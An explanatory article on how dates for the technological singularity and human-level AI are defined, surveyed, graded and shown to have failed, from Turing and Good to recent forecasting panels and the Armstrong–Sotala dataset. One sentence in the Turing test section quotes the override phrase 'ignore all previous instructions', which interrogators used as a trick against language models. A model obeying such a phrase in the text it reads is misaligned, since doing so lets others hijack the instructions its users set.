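# Predicting the singularity: how dates for superintelligent AI are collected, compared and proved wrong

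## What a singularity date refers to

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) makes technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. Researchers disagree about whether it can happen, but people have been predicting dates for it, or for events they expect to lead up to it, since the middle of the twentieth century. These dates come from essays, talks, questionnaires, forecasting panels and mathematical models. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The level matters as much as the year, because one person's "2045" may refer to a machine that does most jobs about as well as a typical worker, and another's to the merging of human brains with computers.

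### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the later discussion goes back to a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

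This reasoning begins with a machine that is already far above human level. Good argued separately for how such a machine could be reached, though later writers who quote the passage tend to leave that step out. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could, at double the cost, build an ultraintelligent one. He did not explain how he arrived at the doubling. If it is right, human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) are almost the same event, and one date will do for both. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine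 would be built in the twentieth century.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three stages. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after; and if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. Good's reasoning about machines designing machines mainly supports the last premise.

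Chalmers reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so a person can accept every premise and still have no date precise enough to plan around. The stages would also be hard to recognise when they come. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard the argument as a talk, complained in a commentary for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define the three terms. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison. They also depend on the assumption that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system, which Chalmers admits one might question.

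### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" came into wide use through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of accelerating progress that seemed to approach a singularity in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence was greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, people living before the singularity have no basis for saying what follows, and he called it "a point where our models must be discarded". He reported that science fiction writers had already run into an opaque wall when they tried to describe the future.

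Vinge described four ways that greater-than-human intelligence could arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Those dates cover its arrival by any of the four routes, not only through AI.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" differently in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, conversing by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He places the singularity later, around 2045, when he expects people to have connected their brains to computers and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He keeps the word as a metaphor for a change too large for present minds to comprehend but, unlike Vinge, expects people to improve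 their own thinking quickly enough to adapt.

This difference in definition shifts the date by about fifteen years, even if nobody disputes the technology. Kurzweil holds that a machine able to pass the 2029 test would already far surpass the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this to pass. The singularity would then be due around 2030 by Vinge's definition. The research group AI Impacts raised a related objection to Kurzweil's earlier book of 2005 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). In that book, Kurzweil expected the computing capacity built each year to equal that of all living human brains by the early 2030s, and to be a billion times greater by the mid-2040s. The book does not explain why only the larger figure should count as a profound disruption.

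Kurzweil rules out literally infinite growth, but a version of the idea from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, allows it. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that human-level AI running on those computers does the work. After the first doubling, the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Physical limits would stop the series somewhere, as Chalmers points out, though perhaps far above human level.

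### The events that people date

Most predictions concern human-level AI, which has cognitive abilities comparable to a person's and which many people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The phrase "human-level AI" is too vague for a questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided it because it provoked resistance, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the same term for a much harder standard, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Below, HLMI has this stricter meaning unless otherwise stated.

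Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they asked respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers have adopted, and to exclude work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. The combined forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, although the two sound like nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

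Newer definitions are more exact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. However, the panel members predicted the year when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which may be later than the year it becomes available.

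| Event | What has to happen | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, weaker sense (Müller and Bostrom) | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040, asked in 2012–13 |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047, asked in 2023 |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2116, asked in 2023 |
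| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panel members agree that a system meets the definition | 2050 among experts, if it happens before 2100; asked in 2026 |
| Singularity (Kurzweil) | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence | About 2045 |

Several of these dates are conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and Grace and colleagues did so for HLMI but not for FAOL. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, makes a stronger assumption, that development runs as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it down. It gives separate dates for three milestones: an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence.

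Giving separate dates for when AI matches humans and when it greatly surpasses them avoids a common confusion. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect machines to match a typical human in most professions in 2040, and to greatly surpass every human in most professions thirty years later. Asked when AI will overtake people, Anna thinks of the typical human and says 2040, while Ben thinks of the best human and says 2070. Anyone who sees only the two years will take Anna for an enthusiast and Ben for a sceptic, even though they agree on everything technical. If they had both expected a gap of two years, they would have said 2040 and 2042, and nobody would have noticed that they were answering different questions.

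Researchers disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within a given time after reaching HLMI in the weaker sense. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. A decade later, starting from the stricter HLMI, the median respondent to Grace and colleagues gave 10% and 60%. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* calls a very fast rise a "hard takeoff" and a slower one a "soft takeoff". A hard takeoff would effectively make the date of human-level AI the deadline for any preparation, while a soft one might give people decades to study human-level systems before facing anything stronger.

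### A spread of years

Even when the event is clearly defined, a single year conveys little of what a forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Headlines tend to report the median date, 2045. But the forecaster sees a 40% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2045, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2045 and 2090, and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

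Suppose a second forecaster gives 10% by 2041, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2052. The median date is the same, but only the first forecaster has much reason to prepare for 2030. If 2060 comes without human-level AI, the second will have been badly wrong, while the first will have given that outcome perhaps one chance in three. A missed median date does not by itself show that a forecast was bad. Good calibration means that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time, so a well-calibrated forecaster who dates many different events should see about half of the median dates pass before the event happens.

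Surveys can recover some of this spread. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves into one for the group. For HLMI, the combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Reporting only 2047 would hide the one-in-ten chance the group gave to HLMI arriving within about four years of the survey.

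The 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute assumes that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, supposing that it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone with exactly those views puts the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their overall median date is later than 2050.

### Who counts as an expert

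Grace and colleagues obtained answers from 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published at leading venues. These researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Researchers who work directly on general AI have thought harder about the question, but they probably chose their field partly because they believe the goal is within reach. Futurists such as Kurzweil offer long arguments, often without probabilities. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, but it is unclear how far that skill extends to events decades away.

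The result can depend on who answers the survey. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median date for HLMI in the weaker sense was 2040. The median for the 29 who came from a list of the most-cited AI authors was 2050. The median for all 170 was 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only those 29 were leading experts in AI. The two groups differed much more on the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, which the conference group put at 90% and the most-cited authors put at 50%.

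Other comparisons show a smaller difference. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2047 for AGI, close to the experts' 2050. Short-range accuracy has not shown which forecasters to believe either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

People still want dates for the singularity, even though the dates disagree and many have failed. Vinge had already heard this complaint by 1993 from the writer Charles Platt, who remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge responded by naming calendar years, so that the deadline would not move each time someone repeated "within thirty years". Today the Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel every month, and the AI Futures Project plans to revise its dates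 regularly. Grace and colleagues list several signs that their own respondents are poor forecasters, but defend asking them because "educated guesses are what we must all rely on".

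## Dated predictions that failed, from the 1950s to 2026

Many of these predictions are now old enough to check. Nearly all of the best-known ones failed, and people who doubt current forecasts often cite them. But the forecasters were usually more careful in the original texts than later retellings suggest, and a few of the events they described did happen, decades late.

### Turing and the imitation game

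The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The computer would have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, roughly 125 megabytes.

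Turing cited estimates of the brain's capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small part of it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might write the whole program in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested building a simple machine with a child's mind and teaching it. He called all this conjecture, and admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

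The year 2000 passed without such a program. In a public online test, GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, passed as human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, against 66% for real people (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*). *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 in five-minute conversations where the interrogator had only one partner. Turing's three-player game is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the two candidates directly. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games of this kind in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The newer GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, won 73% of its games, meaning that interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person.

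Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early. His 30% threshold was also low, since ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of the three-player games overall and 27% of those with participants recruited online. His storage figure was further off than his date. Llama 3.1, another model that interrogators could not reliably tell from a person, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at one binary digit each, they would need about 400 times the storage Turing allowed.

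Turing also gave a much later date for a harder test. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, concludes that his supposed prediction of a pass around 2000 is a myth. She has a point, since fooling people three times in ten is well short of being indistinguishable from them. But the date he gave in 1952 may prove too late. Jones and Bergen let interrogators type whatever they liked, including tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions", and GPT-4.5 still won most of its games, 73 years after the broadcast. Expert interrogators with an hour might do better than the students and online volunteers, who had five minutes.

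### Dartmouth and the chess champion

The proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name is often listed among the failed predictions, but the case for including it is weaker because it gave no date for human-level AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The organisers thought it could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

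Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count the proposal as very wrong because every task in it turned out to be far harder than the organisers expected. That is a fair judgment of the organisers' outlook, but a lenient judge could count the sentence they actually wrote as correct. Their clearest mistake was to think that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers, when the IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory.

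Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, hedged less. Simon gave their joint address at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. They gave no probabilities and no conditions apart from the one about the rules of chess, though Simon did warn the audience that successful programs of this kind were still very few.

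In 1968 the strongest chess programs were well below master level, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in AGIRecord's online list of missed dates. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of the ten Simon and Newell had allowed. Their other predictions are harder to score because they require judging which theorems are important and which music has considerable value. AI has proved important new theorems, but long after 1967, and most psychological theories still do not take the form of programs.

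Simon did not regard any of this as a failure. He called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" when the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons.

### Machines as capable as people

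Predicting general machine intelligence is a bigger claim than predicting mastery of a single skill such as chess, and forecasters varied widely in how firmly they made it. Simon made a second, broader prediction in 1965. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, followed in 1967, and the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | How firmly | Outcome by December 2026 |
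|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines and take over the hardest science | 1978 | A guess | Missed |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Flat statement | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI substantially solved | Within a generation | Flat statement | Missed |
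| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer equivalent to a human mind | 2010 | Extrapolated from computing trends | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Would be surprised otherwise | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Mostly wrong |

Good's first date, 1978, is less famous than his second. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They could educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. He offered the date "for what it is worth". He also thought machines might hit a ceiling and be useful mainly for finding information, translating languages, and writing music and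 poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people, but he thought the odds were against this. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he named no year and expected the ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades".

Good's prediction also deserves a gentler grade than Simon's, because Good said only "more probable than not" while Simon allowed no chance of failure. If Good meant 55%, he gave a 45% chance to the outcome that occurred.

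The most quoted of these predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, according to a note in another online list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026). People still use the article as evidence, and Armstrong and colleagues cite it as their example of a claim that AI was just around the corner. Minsky's 1967 prediction is safer to use because it comes from his own book. It is also much less extreme, because its deadline was a generation, which is several times longer than eight years.

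Moravec was partly right. Before 2010, supercomputers passed the speed he had estimated for a human brain, but nobody knew how to program one to think like a person. As Vinge expected, superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005. The end of his range, 2030, is still four years away.

### Deadlines set by company leaders

Recent forecasters have tended to predict only months or a year or two ahead, so their forecasts can soon be checked. In 2024 Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher Jessica Taylor graded this mostly false, but noted that it is hard to judge because the same model can beat specialists at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. In 2025 Musk went further and said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human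 at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". That deadline, the end of 2026, is a few weeks away.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. When the six months ended that September, Taylor marked the prediction false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines is a poor measure of who does the work. Keenable gives later public estimates of 25–30% at major companies. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei seems to have predicted the trend correctly but set the deadline too early, as Simon and Newell did with chess, though he missed by much less.

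Aidan McLau, whom Taylor quotes, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics) during 2025. None did, an outcome he had given a 40% chance. Victor Taelin made a bolder claim, saying he would bet money that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, which made his prediction easy to grade, and it was false.

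Other entries on these lists are hardly predictions. Marc Benioff's figure of a billion AI agents by the end of 2025 was a sales target for his company, Salesforce. Keenable lists it as a failure but notes that it was a corporate goal.

### Predictions that machines would fall short

People have also been wrong about what computers would not do. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. He compared AI research to alchemy, and described how early successes led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end in disappointment too, and wrongly thought that decent chess computers were still a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues still consider his predictions astonishingly good for an outsider, and note that he was often right for the right reasons, particularly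 about the ambiguity of human language.

In 1965 Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that no direct progress towards intelligent machines could be made with digital computers. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. Dreyfus maintained afterwards that he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues set this aside and judge him only by his 1965 text, because people revise their memories of their own forecasts. The text strongly implies a limit that computers have since passed in chess, translation and ordinary conversation. Simon and Dreyfus were both wrong about chess, since a computer did beat the champion, but three decades after Simon's deadline.

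Some pessimistic claims about AI cannot be proved wrong by what machines do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that machines could never match minds, because any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove, while a person can see that the sentence is true. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this argument sets no limit on what a machine can achieve in practice, so it is unclear what result would count against it. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle similarly held that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing, so even a machine that passed every test would not settle whether he was right.

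Pessimists who make testable predictions are sometimes proved wrong quickly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the press to be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, but OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. Taylor also graded her own 2023 forecast. She had asked language models to write twenty words containing certain exact repetitions, and expected that in 2025 they would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked herself wrong and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason at length before answering.

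### How Kurzweil's predictions were graded

Ray Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for people to calculate a success rate, and their answers range from 7% to 94%. Most of the dispute concerns his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009 and several later years. According to John Rennie's IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil's own tally for 2009 covers 108 predictions. He marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years. His success rate is 94% if the 13 are included and 82% if they are not. Another count that he commissioned found 127 of 147 predictions correct, or 86%.

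Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of 531 judgments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues call the resulting success rate of about 42% impressive, since many of the statements were quite specific. Another grader checked a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited for the 86% figure and judged 7% of it accurate. When volunteers later graded the book's predictions for 2019, they marked about half as plainly false.

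Part of the gap comes from how predictions are counted. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post that announced the nine volunteers' results, observed that Kurzweil and Armstrong divide the text at different points. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would mainly use portable computers, much lighter and thinner than before, and that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. An assessor can record a hit and a miss if this counts as two predictions, but has to choose a single verdict if it counts as one.

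Kurzweil also wrote his predictions for 2009 in the present tense, and a sentence like "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or occasionally Y. He defended his prediction of eyeglass displays by pointing out that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and insisted that they were. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey, which projected that even in 2015 such chips would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Rennie objects that Kurzweil complains of overly literal readings but relies on the exact wording to defend himself.

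Vagueness can also lower a forecaster's score. Another comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that a reader who misunderstands a prediction is grading a roughly random claim about the future, and most random claims are false. But this could hardly explain the whole gap between 42% and 94%. Armstrong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that Kurzweil learns little from his errors, and advise paying more attention to his model of steadily improving computers than to his personal judgment. Most of the graded predictions are about consumer technology. His prediction that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029 is still open, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

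### What lists of failures leave out

Keenable lists 29 people, with one failed prediction each. It includes a prediction only if the deadline passed by 28 August 2026 without the prediction coming true, so correct predictions never appear. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 60% chance each, and six of them happen. Only the four that didn't happen would be eligible for the list, even though the forecaster was perfectly calibrated.

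A more basic problem is that until an event happens, every expired date for it is a miss, no matter who made the forecast or how good the reasoning was. On the day before Deep Blue's victory, everyone who had named an earlier year for a computer chess champion had been wrong, and a list of their failures would have looked like strong evidence that it would never happen. Such a list leaves out people who expected the event much later, because their dates have not arrived, and people who said "never", because they gave no date. Good recalled that when Turing wrote his paper, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. Few people now remember who those scientists were, though histories of the field often repeat Simon's ten-year forecast.

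Taylor sees a related bias in her own collection. People who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect striking things, so a list of such predictions will lean towards optimists even before anyone removes the ones that came true.

Memory distorts the record further. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at Simon's prediction that a computer would become chess champion, because he "knew too much about chess". He placed the speech in 1956, a year before Simon gave it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people who know how things turned out find it hard to judge what was reasonable at the time. They argue that in 1965 a sensible observer would have mistakenly trusted the Dartmouth group over a philosopher with no background in the subject, because the group had built computers and founded information theory.

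A missed date can be evidence against the reasoning behind it. Moravec expected human-level programs to follow once computers were fast enough. Their absence in 2010 is evidence against that assumption, though not against human-level AI itself. The economics blog Conversable Economist draws a similar lesson from Simon and Newell in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Their optimism does not prove later optimists wrong, but it suggests that the people who know a field best can be too excited by its progress to see how much is left to do.

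## Collecting public predictions into a dataset

Comparing every prediction one can find is fairer than listing famous failures, because such a list depends on who chose the entries. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature from 1950 onwards, and they found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) and concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. That conclusion came from a misread column in a spreadsheet, but others still repeat it.

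Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction any statement that narrows what a person should expect of the future. Their 257 predictions therefore included scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to copy, it will cause mass unemployment), plans (scan a human brain and simulate it), and arguments that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or something Armstrong could read as one.

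Armstrong noted in *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that his dataset left out people who simply called AI impossible, a common claim in the early decades, because they gave no date. Later sceptics more often said "in a century or two", which he could record. No dated prediction from before the 1990s was for a date more than fifty years ahead.

### One year for each prediction

Very few of the 95 came with a stated 50% chance. To make them comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, its "median" date for human-level AI. He gave his rules in *AI timeline prediction data* when he published the spreadsheet in August 2012:

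- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, such as a survey, he took the date of the median expert.
- For a forecast that dated only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he kept the date unchanged. There were few of these, and about as many of one kind as of the other.

In 1965, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. The rules don't determine which date to record for this prediction. The last rule leaves the date unchanged, although the machine is well above human level, but "in the twentieth century" could be a range or a deadline. As a range, it runs from 1965 to 2000 and has its midpoint in 1982, 17 years after Good wrote. As a deadline, it means 2000, which is 35 years after. Good's wording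 doesn't settle which reading to use, because it fits a median date of 2000 or any earlier year.

Armstrong gave "during this century" and "within thirty years" as examples of phrases that caused him this trouble, and he decided each case by reading extracts from the sources. His decisions could affect the results, because he and Sotala later counted how many forecasters expected AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and Good's statement falls inside that range on one reading and well outside it on the other.

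Armstrong admitted that some biases had certainly crept in, and he published a second copy of the data without his estimates. He invited readers to work out their own median dates from it, and told them to set their criteria before they started.

### When experts can be expected to do well

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. The psychologist Shanteau had argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that experts' performance depends partly on the kind of task they face. Armstrong and Sotala combined this work with later research into a list of conditions, paraphrased here.

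| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
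| They get feedback | They get none |
| Objective analysis is possible | They have only subjective judgment |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Later research included Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had long studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition develops only when a situation contains reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. An experienced nurse can often tell that a newborn is developing an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurse has seen many sick infants. A stock trader can't learn to predict prices this way, because a stock's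 price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it.

Predicted dates for human-level AI do badly on both conditions. Nobody knows which present-day signs are reliable, and nobody has had any practice, since the event has never happened. A researcher who said in 1970 that AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years to find out they were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala regarded this lack of feedback as the main problem. The only condition they thought clearly favourable was that people expect and tolerate errors in this kind of forecast.

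Kahneman and Klein found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. AI researchers get quick feedback on which experiments work, so they could be excellent at judging that and still have no special skill at predicting when events decades away will happen. Their confidence in a prediction would be a poor guide to its accuracy, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one.

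The argument is still only a reason for suspicion. Kahneman and Klein's most pessimistic example was politics, where highly educated specialists made long-range forecasts no better than those of newspaper readers. AI may be more regular than politics, particularly where it depends on steady growth in computing. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts, the research group that had questioned Kurzweil's dates, objected that experts predict some things very well, including the existence of the Higgs boson. The group agreed that AI looks like one of the harder cases, but it had not investigated how bad "poor" performance would be.

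Forecasters can also improve their predictions by splitting the problem into parts, building a model and fitting it to data, or making interim predictions that will soon be tested. Armstrong and Sotala found that some had done so, but a surprising number had relied on feeling alone. Their two examples of this were Good's 1962 forecast and an unpublished 2007 paper in which Armstrong himself predicted AI for 2207. He included that date in the data but said he no longer stood by it.

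### Experts, amateurs and failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they judged to be from experts with 33 they judged to be from journalists, writers and other amateurs. The expert dates were scattered over the whole range, often fifty years apart. Seven of the 95 predictions named a year after 2100, including three from the expert group.

Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead each forecaster had looked, and the distributions for experts and non-experts had almost the same shape. Experts put AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar distribution. They concluded that there was "no indication that experts brought any added value" in estimating when AI would arrive. They also used the data to test whether forecasters favour dates within their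 own lifetimes or about twenty years away.

The similarity between the experts' and amateurs' dates would have been weak evidence even if the groups had been sorted correctly. Armstrong and Sotala judged it by looking at the graphs, without a statistical test. Two groups can also give the same dates because both are well informed, or because the amateurs got their dates from the experts. AI Impacts raised the second possibility and added that the finding, if true, would count only weakly against expertise.

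The comparison with failed predictions is not much stronger. Armstrong accepted that the recent forecasters were not necessarily mistaken, but he thought it extremely unlikely that well-informed, unbiased people would give the same spread of answers as their mistaken predecessors. His suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on 15 predictions, most of them made before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s.

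### The misread column

In May 2016 Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet did not sort people into experts and non-experts. Its "expert authority" column was one of eight that recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date. Others were for causal models, philosophical arguments and restatements of earlier predictions. The spreadsheet gave 62 predictions the "expert authority" label and left 33 without it, the same numbers as in the expert and non-expert groups in Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

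The expert label seems to have covered experts who gave a date from intuition without further reasons, and non-experts who relied on the judgment of experts. A journalist who quoted an AI researcher would therefore have counted as an expert, while an AI researcher who argued from trends in computing would have counted as an amateur.

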